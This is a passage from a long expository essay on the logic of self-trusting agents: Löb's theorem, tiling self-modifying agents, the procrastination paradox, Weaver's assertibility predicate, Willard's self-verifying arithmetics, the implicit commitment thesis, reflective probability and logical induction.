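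To see that the repaired series is consistent, suppose T₀ proves 0 = 1. The proof would have a first false line. The axioms of PA are true and the rules of inference preserve truth, so this line must be one of the new axioms. A new axiom of T₀ is false only if C(0) holds and T₁ proves something false. The proof in T₁ also has a first false line, so C(1) holds and T₂ proves something false, and so on up the series. So if T₀ is inconsistent, C(n) holds for every n and ZF is consistent.

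PA with a notion of arithmetical truth added can formalize this whole argument. If T₀ contained a contradiction, that system could verify it and thereby prove that ZF is consistent. But the system cannot prove this, because ZF can reproduce all its proofs, and ZF would then prove its own consistency. So T₀ contains no contradiction.

Even with this condition, T₀ can prove that if C(n) held for every n, the indices could go up and the collapse would follow. It therefore proves that C(n) fails for some n, which means that ZF is inconsistent. This conclusion is false, and T₀ also proves C(n) for each particular n. Solovay's system E, which proves that PA is inconsistent, follows the same pattern. An agent that uses T₀ is in effect sure that the chain of trust breaks at some generation, but it can keep building successors because the break never comes.

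So the series tiles indefinitely, but it fails the requirement of coherent quantified belief about as badly as a consistent theory can. It also does poorly on reflective trust. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a later MIRI workshop, calls the series "Marcello's Waterfall" after Herreshoff and points out that the agent can rely on its successors but not on its current self. It would want to rewrite itself every time it examined its own code.

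### Safe for κ steps

The other repair, *parametric polymorphism*, lets every generation use the same system. The system has a new symbol, κ, which stands for a whole number. Its axioms do not say which number. For each formula φ there is an axiom:

if κ > 0 and this system proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ

For example, if the system proves "the dam will hold for κ days" and κ is above 0, then the dam will hold for κ − 1 days. If a proved statement does not mention κ, it is true whenever κ is above 0. Löb's theorem does not block this, because the system never proves that κ is above 0.

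If the underlying arithmetic is sound, all the system's axioms are true for every value of κ, with the other symbols keeping their ordinary meaning. The proof is by induction. When κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their "if" part is false. Now suppose all the axioms are true when κ is n. Then everything the system proves is also true when κ is n, which is what the new axioms claim when κ is n + 1, since κ − 1 is then n. So the axioms are true for n + 1 as well. The system is therefore consistent and, unlike the waterfall, proves nothing false about numbers.

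An agent in this scheme takes an action only if it has proved the action safe for the next κ steps. Suppose a parent considers building a child that will start work one step from now under the same rule. The child will take only actions that the system has proved safe for κ steps. If κ is above 0, the new axiom lets the parent infer from such a proof that the child's action is safe for κ − 1 steps, counted from that action. The parent's own step brings the total to κ. If κ is 0, there are no steps to check. Either way, building the child is safe for κ steps, which is all the parent's rule requires. The child can use the same argument to build a grandchild. People outside the system know that κ could be any number, so they can read each proof as a guarantee for as many steps as they like.

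This meets the requirement of indefinite tiling. It partly meets the requirement of coherent quantified belief, since the agent proves the general claim about hydras, but only on the assumption that κ is above 0. On reflective trust, *Vingean Reflection* reports that the agent can approve an exact copy of itself as its own future version, a test that the waterfall fails. Yudkowsky objected that the agent passes only on a technicality, because it trusts future versions only for being in the future. It is also unclear what an agent would take κ to be.

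Neither repair provides naturalistic trust. *Vingean Reflection* describes an agent facing a hard decision that a copy of itself has already worked out in the same circumstances. Following the copy would save time. But a κ agent can conclude from the copy's proof only that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps, and it needs to establish safety for κ steps. It can therefore rely on a copy's later decisions but not on the copy's answer to the current one. Similarly, a waterfall agent could follow its child's choice but not the choice of an agent equal to itself.

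The same post tells of an agent that runs short of memory and writes a hard-won theorem in a notebook. When it reads the entry a week later, it knows that it once proved the theorem, and most of these designs give it no way to conclude that the theorem is true. (Weaver's notion of assertibility partly answers this problem.)

A reader of the post replied that imitation should sometimes fail. Suppose a perfect predictor tells the agent which action it is about to take. The agent knows that it takes only safe actions, so it concludes that this one is safe and takes it. The same reasoning would apply to any action the predictor named. The reader wanted some version of the agent to have checked every decision, and the post now specifies that the copy decided for itself.

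### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares use the *procrastination paradox* to show what can go wrong when an agent fully trusts its successors. In their example, an agent's only goal is for a button to be pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or leave everything unchanged until the next step. It reasons: "Suppose I don't press it now. At the next step I will either press it or have found an argument that it will get pressed later anyway. In both cases the button gets pressed, so I can leave it for now." It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button.

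The argument applies to any endless series of theories in which each proves the next sound. Let agent i use Tᵢ and press the button unless Tᵢ proves that a later agent will. Tᵢ proves that agent i + 1 will either press the button or have a proof in Tᵢ₊₁ that a still later agent will. Since Tᵢ also proves that Tᵢ₊₁ is sound, it proves that some later agent presses the button, so agent i does not press it. This holds for every i, so no agent ever presses the button, and every theory in the series has proved a false statement.

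Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a general theorem due to Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong: if each theory in an infinite series extending PA proves the soundness of the next, all of them have only non-standard models. In such a model the button does get pressed, but only at a time numbered by one of the model's extra elements. The waterfall is a series of this kind, so no choice of condition could have made all its theories sound, and some false statement like the one about ZF was unavoidable.

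An agent that uses plain ZFC presses the button immediately, because it cannot prove that its later self will press it and so cannot justify waiting. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the paradox, and that anyone who removes the obstacle must take care not to reintroduce the paradox.

Parametric polymorphism avoids this problem. If the goal is for the button to be pressed within κ steps, an agent that wants to wait must prove that waiting meets this goal. It can't, because κ might be 0, in which case only pressing the button now would meet the goal.

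Fallenstein found another way out, a series of *sound* theories in which each proves only that the next is consistent. Consistency is enough to guarantee that any claim the theory proves of the form "for every time t, X holds at t" is true, provided a computer can check each case. If such a claim were false, it would fail at some particular time, and a theory as strong as PA could prove that failure by calculation. If the theory also proved the general claim, it would contradict itself.

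"The AI never destroys the world" has the right form, as long as a computer can check what happens up to any given time. "Someone will eventually press the button" does not, because no finite wait can refute it. An agent that uses these theories can approve an unlimited sequence of rewrites for the first kind of goal, but cannot use them to justify putting off the second kind.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that add up benefits over time, provided that later benefits count for less, so that the possible total is finite. An action does at least as well as some default exactly when, for every pair of dates, the action's benefits up to the first date plus the most that could follow are at least as great as the default's benefits up to the second. A computer can check this for each pair of dates, so the claim that the action does at least as well has the required form.

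Some readers doubt that the paradox matters. One commenter on the post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* asked whether agents could really leave the button to their successors forever, and suspected that the problem came from allowing infinite time. The person who replied agreed with much of this. If the universe is finite, or the first agent builds in a countdown, some agent has no successor to rely on and presses the button. Giving later benefits less weight may also solve the problem, but the same person asked whether a wonderful civilisation that dies after some fixed time could ever be almost as good as one that lasts.

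The commenter's best argument for taking the paradox seriously was that any human sees at once that the agent should press the button now, so a model that doesn't reach this conclusion is missing something about good reasoning. That seems right to me as far as it goes, but it is easy to add a deadline.

 The paradox is better evidence that a principle of trust is unsound than a forecast of what a machine would do.

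### Agents that do not act on proofs

Real agents rarely wait for a proof before they act. Fallenstein and Soares call the assumption that they do unrealistic, but give two reasons for starting with it. First, formal logic is poorly suited to reasoning about the physical world but well suited to reasoning about source code, and they expect self-improving systems to use it whenever they need very high confidence in some property of a future version. Second, they expect the same difficulties to arise in other frameworks. MIRI also concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but calls formal logic the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

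The more times an agent rewrites itself, the more confident it needs to be that each rewrite is safe. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-million chance of a damaging mistake, an agent that rewrote itself a billion times would make about a thousand such mistakes.

Soares and Fallenstein use chess to argue that idealised models can be useful even when nobody can build them. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. The tree is far too big for anyone to build that player, but the idea of searching it makes practical chess programs understandable. Proof-based agents may not turn out to be as useful a model as Shannon's tree, and some of the people who worked on them have since moved to a different model.

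*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not carry over to reasoning with probabilities. This suggests that much simpler tiling results may be possible for probabilistic reasoning. Abram Demski has also argued that an agent is better modelled as maximising expected value than as proving a safety condition for every action, and that the proof-based solutions look more suspicious.

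Probabilities alone don't solve the problem, though. Fallenstein and Soares note that an earlier probabilistic system, by Paul Christiano and others, is vulnerable to almost the same form of the procrastination paradox as the proof-based systems. The post on reflective oracles gives a simple version. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the device. Each agent must press the button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1, and otherwise may choose whether to press it. The oracle's only consistent answer is that this probability is 1, so no agent has to press the button.

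Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A design tiles if an agent's earlier stages trust its later ones in this sense. Many ordinary designs do not tile. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. The predictor asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads, and pays the agent $100 if it lands tails, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, and under most decision theories it should refuse. An agent that follows one of these theories would therefore gain by rewriting itself before the toss so that it would pay.

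*Updateless decision theory* removes this incentive by telling the agent to take whatever action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy (its response to every possible observation) at once. If only outward behaviour affects how well things go, then for every policy that involves self-modification, an equally good one produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof takes a few lines, and Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying. The agent settles all its choices in a single calculation, so it never has to rely on a later self whose choice it does not know.

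Their more interesting theorem concerns an agent that chooses one action at a time. Consider a self-modification that would force one particular later choice. The argument that the agent gains nothing from it runs as follows:

1. The modification is worth the same as an outwardly identical action without the rewiring, given that the later choice goes the way the modification would have forced it.
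2. That is worth no more than the best available combination of a present action and a later choice.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the later choice to its own decision procedure.
4. The agent knows that it will in fact use that procedure, so it can do as well with some ordinary action now.

The agent does not need to know which later choice it will make, so the result respects the Vingean principle. But line 3 rests on strong assumptions. The agent must think that the later choice that looks best on its own will also be best combined with its present action. It must also value its unknown later choice at least as highly as it would if it knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it comes close to violating the Vingean principle. The proof also requires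 the agent to have credences about its own credences, and Demski and colleagues have not worked out how to supply these consistently for an agent with limited computing power. They present the results as sketches.

All the probabilities in the theorem are the agent's own, and nothing requires them to be reasonable. An agent with a prior of exactly 0 for two-headed coins could satisfy every assumption. It would see nothing to gain from changing how it will bet later, even though it knows that no run of heads would convince it the coin is two-headed. Proof-based agents have a similar weakness. A parent that accepts its child's proofs because they both use the same proof system will pass on any fault in that system.

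## Logics that affirm their own soundness in a weaker sense

The designers of Weaver's machine could partly repair it without any new logic by programming it to treat "A is provable" as licensing any action that the sentence A licenses. The machine could then act on its assistant's report without fetching the proof.

This repair has gaps. Suppose the machine knows only that at least one of two reports, "A" and "A is provable", is true. A holds either way, so the machine ought to act. But it can prove only "A, or A is provable", and can't derive either half from that. Weaver calls this the problem of *disjunctive trust*.

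The designers could add this combination to the list of licences, but they would soon meet others. For instance, the machine may have proved that it can prove A(n) for every n, without being able to prove "for every n, A(n)". Weaver shows that no consistent system containing PA can always infer the second from the first. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in this system". The system can prove that it proves every A(n), by the argument behind Grobner's selector. The inference would then give it a proof of its own consistency.

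The machine also cannot always read "A is provable" as "A". PA proves "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1", which is Gödel's theorem applied to PA itself. Removing "PA proves" from both places gives "if Con(PA), then 0 = 1", which is false.

### Assertible instead of true

Weaver's solution is a new predicate, "is assertible". A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. In mathematics this means a proof in the informal sense, as opposed to a derivation in some particular formal system. The predicate has six axioms:

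- "A and B" is assertible exactly when A is assertible and B is assertible.
- "A or B" is assertible exactly when A is assertible or B is assertible.
- "For every n, A(n)" is assertible exactly when A(n) is assertible for every n.
- "For some n, A(n)" is assertible if A(n) is assertible for some n.
- If "if A then B" is assertible and A is assertible, then B is assertible.
- If A, then A is assertible.

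Weaver calls the last axiom *capture*. It relies on the idea that one can always recognise a proof as a proof, so anyone who has a proof of A can turn it into a proof that A has a proof. The converse, *release*, is "if A is assertible, then A". Weaver leaves it out because accepting it means accepting that all proofs are sound at once, including proofs that use release itself.

The logic is also *intuitionistic*, so it doesn't assume "A or not A" for every A. Proofs can refer to one another, so the validity of each may depend on the other's. Weaver therefore thinks we can't assume that every claim of assertibility is either true or false. Weaver keeps "A or not A" for sentences of ordinary arithmetic, which don't mention assertibility.

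Both omissions matter for the sentence L, "this sentence is not assertible":

1. Suppose L. Then L is not assertible, since that is what L means.
2. By capture, L is also assertible.
3. This is a contradiction, so not L.
4. By capture, "not L" is assertible.

Line 3 amounts to "it is not the case that L is not assertible". In ordinary logic the two negations cancel, so L would be assertible along with "not L", and 0 = 1 would be assertible too. In intuitionistic logic they don't cancel, and it follows only that if L is assertible, so is 0 = 1. Adding Release would be worse, because the system would then prove both L and "not L". "L is assertible" would imply L, which line 3 refutes, so L would not be assertible, and "L is not assertible" is L itself.

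Weaver builds the full system from a system S in the language of arithmetic, such as PA, by adding the new predicate, its axioms, and one further axiom stating that all the other axioms are assertible. Capture implies that the further axiom is assertible too. Each line of a proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and if a line B follows from A and "if A then B", and both of those are assertible, then so is B. The system can therefore prove, as a single sentence, that all its theorems are assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because without release the system can't conclude that its theorems are true. Similarly, it proves that its own consistency is assertible, but not that it is consistent.

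If S is sound, the new system proves no false sentence of arithmetic. It also never proves that such a sentence is assertible, or that it is assertible that the sentence is assertible, and so on. Weaver's proof builds a list of false sentences in stages. The first stage contains the false sentences of arithmetic and no simple claim that some sentence is assertible. At each later stage, "A is assertible" joins the list if A was on it at the stage before. No axiom joins the list, and the rule of inference never produces a sentence on the list from sentences off it, so no theorem is on the list.

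This guarantee depends on S being sound. If S is Solovay's system E, which is consistent but proves that 0 = 1 has a proof, the new system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. It also affirms its own theorems in the same words as a system built on PA, so the affirmation is no evidence that the system is free of faults.

Another limitation is that if S is consistent, the new system can never prove that any sentence is *not* assertible. Weaver points out that, in that case, all the axioms hold under an interpretation that counts every sentence as assertible, even 0 = 1. An agent can use the predicate to express confidence in its conclusions, but it can't use these axioms to establish that one of them lacks justification.

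For an agent that must act, Weaver adds the *box rule*: whenever A licenses an action, so does "A is assertible". In disjunctive trust, the machine has proved "A, or A is provable". Since everything provable is assertible, it can infer "A, or A is assertible". By capture, A is assertible in either case, so the machine may act. If it has proved that it can prove A(n) for every n, the third axiom lets it infer that "for every n, A(n)" is assertible. The agent that finds an old theorem in its notebook can also act on it.

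The machine still hasn't proved A, but the box rule requires it to act as if it had. The reason for thinking this safe is the designers' own belief that S is sound.

Weaver finds it much harder to justify building a successor that acts for itself. One cautious option is to let the successor prove theorems but not act. Weaver also sketches an endless chain of agents in which each must prove a statement that repeats "it is assertible that" many times before stating the goal, with one fewer repetition in each generation. An ordinary whole number would eventually reach zero, so the number of repetitions has to be non-standard, and Weaver doubts that the problem has a standard solution.

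### Arithmetic too weak for Gödel's argument

The logician Dan Willard built systems that do prove their own consistency. The proof is one line long, because the systems have an axiom to this effect:

"There is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this sentence."

Anyone can write such an axiom using the kind of self-reference used in the proof of Löb's theorem. But if we add it to PA, the enlarged system proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Willard (2011) remarks in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* that most logicians have hesitated to use the axiom for this reason.

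Willard weakens a system's arithmetic so that the system can safely affirm its own consistency. The best-known of these systems can prove that every two numbers have a sum, but not that every two numbers have a product. It can still check that 6 × 7 = 42, because it treats multiplication as a relation between three numbers.

The difference is how fast numbers grow. Doubling 2 ten times gives 2,048, which has 12 binary digits. Squaring it ten times gives 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 1,025. Both definitions take eleven short lines. Gödel's argument needs a number that codes a text containing its own definition. Repeated squaring produces numbers with enough digits to code the lines that define them, but repeated doubling does not. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard, 2020) offers this as the intuition behind a much longer proof.

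The method of proof matters too. These systems use *semantic tableaux*, which prove a sentence by assuming its negation and breaking that into parts, branching wherever there are alternatives, until every branch contains a contradiction. The method yields the same theorems as the usual rules, but proofs can be much longer because it has no rule for proving a lemma once and then using it.

Willard found that this restriction is essential. Suppose we allow every sentence of the form "φ or not φ" as an axiom of logic. These sentences are already theorems, but as axioms they let a proof of ψ split into a branch with φ and a branch with "not φ". A proof of φ closes the second branch, and a proof of "if φ then ψ" closes the first. The prover can therefore use φ as a lemma, which shortens proofs enough to make Gödel's argument work again. The self-referring axiom now covers these shorter proofs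 too, so the system becomes inconsistent.

There is a trade-off between arithmetic and rules of proof. Some of Willard's systems can prove their own consistency under the usual rules of proof, but they can't prove that every number has a successor. Results by Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others show that no natural system can prove both.

In other respects these systems are strong. Starting from PA, Willard gets a system that proves, in a slightly different language, every theorem of PA of the form "for every n, X holds of n", where a computer can check each case. For each sentence of this form, the system has an axiom that if PA proves the sentence, the sentence is true. One of these axioms covers 0 = 1, so the system proves that PA is consistent, which PA itself cannot prove. The system still cannot prove that every number has a square.

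Willard compares the self-consistency axiom to an "almost instinctive form of faith" and says that it is less than a full proof. The motive is psychological as well as mathematical, since Willard finds it hard to see how people could bring themselves to think at all without tentatively presuming that their thinking is consistent. But the axiom doesn't show that a particular system is consistent, because we could add it to an inconsistent system just as easily. The assurance comes from Willard's theorem that the construction gives a consistent system whenever the starting axioms are true, and we can use that theorem only if we already trust those axioms.

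### Belief without positive introspection

The reasoner who found the note "You will never believe this sentence" got into trouble partly because she noticed her own belief. This step relies on *positive introspection*, the principle that anyone who believes φ also believes that she believes it. Ahrenbach proposes dropping this principle, which corresponds to the derivability condition D3.

The standard logics all contain it in some form. KD45 has it as an axiom for belief, and S4, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka used as a logic of knowledge, has it as an axiom for knowledge. S5 has *negative introspection* instead, which means that an agent who doesn't know something knows that she doesn't know it. Positive introspection follows:

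1. Suppose she knows φ. Then "I don't know φ" is false, so she doesn't know it.
2. By negative introspection, she knows that she doesn't know it.
3. She also knows that if she didn't know φ, she would know that she didn't.
4. So she can work out that she does know φ.

Löb's theorem applies to all three logics once self-referring sentences are allowed. S4 fails in the same way as S5 because it also contains "if the agent knows φ, then φ".

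Ahrenbach's two replacement logics drop both kinds of introspection. They keep the principles that knowledge is true, that knowledge implies belief and that beliefs never contradict each other. One logic adds that an agent believes φ only if her beliefs don't rule out that she knows φ. The other adds that she believes φ only if her knowledge doesn't rule this out. Ahrenbach rejects the stronger requirement that she believe that she knows φ, because it would bring back positive introspection and because a cautious agent shouldn't think that all her beliefs amount to knowledge.

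If we consider only belief and not knowledge, dropping introspection lets the reasoner avoid the note's contradiction. There are two possible situations, one where the note is true and she doesn't believe it, and one where the note is false and she does. In each, she is convinced that she is in the other. Her beliefs are consistent in both, and in both she believes that they are. But she avoids the contradiction by being wrong about her own mind, since when she believes the note, she is also convinced that she doesn't believe it.

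The added link between belief and knowledge brings the contradiction back. She can't know the note, because it would then be true and she would believe it, which would make it false. Ahrenbach's logics have a rule that the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so she knows, and believes, that she doesn't know the note. In either logic, it follows that she doesn't believe the note. That is what the note means, so the logic has proved the note. By the rule, she knows the note and therefore believes it, which contradicts the earlier result.

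The principles about knowledge lead to a contradiction even without this link. Take the sentence "She does not know this sentence". If she knew it, it would be true, and so she wouldn't know it. Therefore she doesn't know it. That is what the sentence means, so we have proved it. By the same rule as before, she then knows it, which is a contradiction. This argument, a version of the *paradox of the knower*, uses neither introspection nor Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach's test for a safe logic is whether one can derive Löb's theorem in it, so the test does not detect this contradiction.

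This strengthens the reply that the standard logics never contained self-referring sentences. S5 is consistent without such sentences and needs no replacement, and adding them makes the replacements fail as well as S5.

A logic of knowledge that allows these sentences would have to weaken something else, perhaps the principle that knowledge is true. Smullyan described "modest" reasoners, who believe "if I believe φ, then φ" only when they already believe φ, much as PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it proves φ. Ahrenbach considers weakening the principle that knowledge is true but is unwilling to give it up because it is so well established in philosophy.

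### Does accepting PA mean accepting that it is sound?

Most people who use PA think it is consistent, and it would be odd to rely on its theorems while refusing to grant this. According to the *implicit commitment thesis*, anyone who accepts a system like PA is thereby committed to statements the system cannot prove, such as Con(PA) or the soundness scheme. *Reflecting on believability* (Głowacki and Łełyk, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the thesis. The stronger version obliges a person who accepts PA to accept these statements, while the weaker one only entitles her to.

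The obvious argument for PA's soundness is that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so its theorems are true. But it adds a theory of truth to PA. As Brauer points out in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (2022), we then have to ask what justifies that theory.

Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, derive the commitment from two other principles. Under *Invariance*, if a simple procedure verifiably turns every proof in one system into a proof of the same statement in another, anyone who accepts the second system has all the commitments of the first. Under *Reflection*, if a weak arithmetic can verify that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of a system, anyone who accepts the system is committed to "for every n, φ(n)".

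For each particular number n, PA proves "if n codes a proof of A, then A". We can add all these theorems to PA as axioms. By reflection, anyone who accepts the resulting system is committed to "for every n, if n codes a proof of A, then A", which is the soundness statement for A. The added axioms are redundant, so by invariance anyone who accepts the original PA has the same commitment.

Łełyk and Nicolai show that either principle alone can be satisfied without going beyond the theorems of PA. Together, the two principles let a reasoner move from "PA proves each instance" to "every instance is true", a step that can't be made within PA. A doubter can therefore resist the derivation by accepting reflection for PA's original axioms but not for theorems relabelled as axioms. The derivation is still useful because it shows exactly what the doubter has to reject.

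Brauer argues that if we are certain of some axioms, we are in a position to be certain of their soundness scheme, "if φ is provable from the axioms, then φ". We are *mathematically certain* of a claim if we have no mathematical reason to doubt it. If we had a reason to doubt the scheme, there would have to be a plausible scenario in which some φ is provable from the axioms but false. At least one axiom would also be false in that scenario, so we would have a reason to doubt the axioms and would not be certain of them.

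We can never be certain that a particular machine-checkable list of axioms yields exactly the things we are mathematically certain of. If we were, we could also be certain that the list is consistent, but by Gödel's theorem the list doesn't yield its own consistency.

I think this is the best argument for the thesis, but it only extends certainty that someone already has. The second bookkeeper may feel sure of her method, but certainty in Brauer's sense requires having no reason for doubt, and she has one whenever she gives the wrong change. The argument also doesn't reassure someone who already has doubts about PA's induction axioms.

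Brauer also doubts that it extends to beliefs with weaker support. If being justified in believing a system always justified us in believing anything it proves, nobody could ever be justified in believing an inconsistent system, however well hidden the contradiction, because the system would prove 0 = 1 and nobody is ever justified in believing that. This standard is very strict, since mathematicians who trusted Lean's kernel just before Kumar's proof appeared presumably had good reason to, even though the kernel would have accepted a proof of False.

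For such cases some philosophers, including Leon Horsten, appeal to *entitlement*. They hold that we may assume by default, without evidence, that the theories we use are consistent, because mathematical inquiry presupposes it. Entitlement covers more theories than Brauer's argument but gives weaker support. A purely practical argument, that an inconsistent system would make all reasoning worthless, is weaker still, because the system might serve perfectly well if the shortest proof of a contradiction were too long for anyone to write down.

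The philosopher Walter Dean rejects the thesis, arguing that a person can coherently accept PA without accepting anything stronger. *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance* (Colclough, 2024) explains the objection using Daniel Isaacson's view that PA's theorems are exactly the truths we can see directly from understanding what the natural numbers are. To see that Con(PA) is true, we have to read it as a claim about proofs, which takes more than an understanding of numbers. Someone who accepts PA on Isaacson's grounds therefore needs a separate reason to accept Con(PA).

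Brauer concedes the point for a creature with no general concept of proof, such as a very intelligent animal that can reason about numbers. Humans have this concept or can acquire it, and Brauer thinks the commitment holds for anyone who has it. Weaver's machine would also have the concept, since it has to understand what a report of a proof means.

As a compromise, Colclough suggests that accepting PA might commit us to new principles about the truth of PA's sentences that yield no new theorems of arithmetic. This is consistent with Isaacson's view, but it can't help a machine infer A from "A is provable", because the missing conditional, "if A is provable, then A", is itself a sentence of arithmetic.

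The implicit commitment thesis also matters when choosing between systems. *Arithmetical pluralists* hold that systems that contradict each other, such as PA plus Con(PA) and Solovay's E, can be equally legitimate. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) points out that the thesis would justify adding Con(PA) to PA.

A reasoner can also use its commitment to soundness as a test. According to *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026), we should trust principles about truth only if they stay consistent when we add the claim that they are sound. The same test exposes the fault in E, because adding "if E proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" to E immediately produces a contradiction. A search through E's theorems would never expose this fault.

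The test does not detect every fault. Suppose ZF is consistent and a reasoner uses PA plus the false axiom "ZF is inconsistent". By Gödel's theorem, adding this axiom to ZF leaves it consistent. The enlarged ZF proves that all the reasoner's axioms are true, and therefore that its system is sound. So the reasoner can add its whole soundness scheme without reaching a contradiction, and it will keep the false axiom.

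## An algorithm that learns how far to trust its own mathematical guesses

A formal system either proves a sentence or doesn't, and so far every reasoner in arithmetic has worked that way. Levine points out that FairBot's search is also binary. Most mathematicians also have views about statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. An agent faces *logical uncertainty* when it has to assign something like probabilities to such statements. Some of these statements can be about the agent's own credences.

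### Credences that describe themselves

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász considered a function P that assigns a probability to every sentence of a language that includes a symbol for P itself. They required P to be *coherent*, meaning that it gives every theorem probability 1 and that P(A) always equals P(A and B) + P(A and not B). They also wanted P to describe its own values correctly.

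P cannot be completely accurate about its own probabilities. Let G be the sentence "P(G) < 0.5", built by the same method as L in the proof of Löb's theorem. Suppose that P is certain of every true statement of the form "P(φ) < r" or "P(φ) ≥ r", where r is a fraction.

- If P(G) is below 0.5, P is certain of "P(G) < 0.5". That is G, so P(G) = 1.
- If P(G) is 0.5 or more, P is certain that G is false, so P(G) = 0.

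Both cases are contradictory. The *reflection principle* of 2013 asks for slightly less. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The principle covers only intervals that exclude their endpoints. It still rules out any value of P(G) other than 0.5, by the same reasoning as before. But if P(G) is 0.5, every interval the principle applies to contains numbers on both sides of 0.5. P must assign probability 1 to the statement that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for any closer limits around 0.5, but the principle doesn't require it to settle which side of 0.5 P(G) is on. P can therefore give "P(G) < 0.5" a probability of 0.5, as coherence requires.

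P then assigns probability 1 to P(G) being within 1/n of 0.5, for each particular n, and probability 0.5 to P(G) being below 0.5. A number below 0.5 can satisfy all these bounds only if it is infinitely close to 0.5. The leftover error ends up among non-standard numbers, as it does with Solovay's system E.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a language cannot define its own truth. The proof that a suitable P exists matches each coherent probability assignment P with the collection of coherent assignments Q that describe P in the way the principle demands. This collection is never empty, because it contains the Q that gives probability 1 to every sentence that is true when the language's probability symbol stands for P. It also contains the average of any two of its members. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees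 that some P belongs to its own collection and so describes itself. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* credits Christiano with the fixed-point idea and notes that the argument doesn't provide a way to compute P.

P also obeys the reflection principle without being able to be certain of it. Suppose P were certain of its own coherence and of the instance "if P(G) < 0.5, then P('P(G) < 0.5') = 1". If P(G) were less than 0.5, this instance would give P(G) = 1, a contradiction. So P would be certain that P(G) is at least 0.5, which makes G false, and P(G) would be 0. But since 0 < 0.5, the principle would then make P certain of G, contradicting P(G) = 0. Similarly, PA's soundness scheme is true, but PA can't prove it.

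*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* looks for a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem by studying the sentence "This sentence is probably true", or H, which is equivalent to "P(H) > 0.5". PA has to prove Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability, but the reflection principle allows both P(H) = 1 and P(H) = 0.

### A market in sentences

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced *logical induction*, along with an algorithm for it. A short version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, followed in 2017. Logical induction addresses the problem that standard probability theory requires credence 1 in every theorem from the start, however long the proof, which is impossible for a reasoner with limited time.

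The method treats credences as market prices. A slow process publishes proved sentences. By day n, it might have published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The market sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence φ, and a share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The *traders* are programs that place orders based on the prices. A trader must compute its order for day n in time polynomial in n, and the order's size must vary continuously with the prices.

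*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that logical induction values shares in every *plausible world*. A plausible world labels each sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proved so far. Unprovable sentences can therefore have sensible prices too. If shares paid out only on proof, prices would measure how likely a sentence is to be provable. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if neither φ nor ψ is ever proved.

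A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth has a lower bound but no upper bound across all days and plausible worlds. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it. This condition is the *logical induction criterion*, and all the results below follow from it.

For example, take a list of digits of π so far out that no fast program can predict them, and let the nth sentence be "the nth digit on the list is even". About half of these sentences are true. Suppose the market prices each one at 0.7 on its day. A trader can sell a share of each sentence, receiving 70 cents now and owing $1 if the digit turns out to be even. Over 100 sentences, the trader collects $70 and pays out about $50, for an average gain of about 20 cents per share.

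The trader has to limit its open bets. Until someone computes the digits, there is a plausible world in which all of them are even, and a trader with 1,000 unsettled sales would be $300 in debt there. So it sells one share at a time and waits for each bet to settle before making the next. Its gains are then unlimited while its possible losses are limited, which the criterion rules out for a logical inductor. The price therefore can't stay at 0.7. The trader would still gain an average of 0.1 a share at a price of 0.6, and 0.01 at 0.51. If the price fell below 0.5, another trader could profit by buying. So the prices must approach 0.5.

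An algorithm that meets the criterion has to set prices that no efficient trader can exploit, although the traders' orders depend on those prices. It does this in three steps:

1. Give each trader a budget. The algorithm runs through a list of all efficient traders and lets the kth one start on day k. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down a copy's orders whenever it might lose more than its budget.
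2. Combine the copies into one large trader. The copy of trader k with a budget of $b has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so that all the copies together can lose at most $2.
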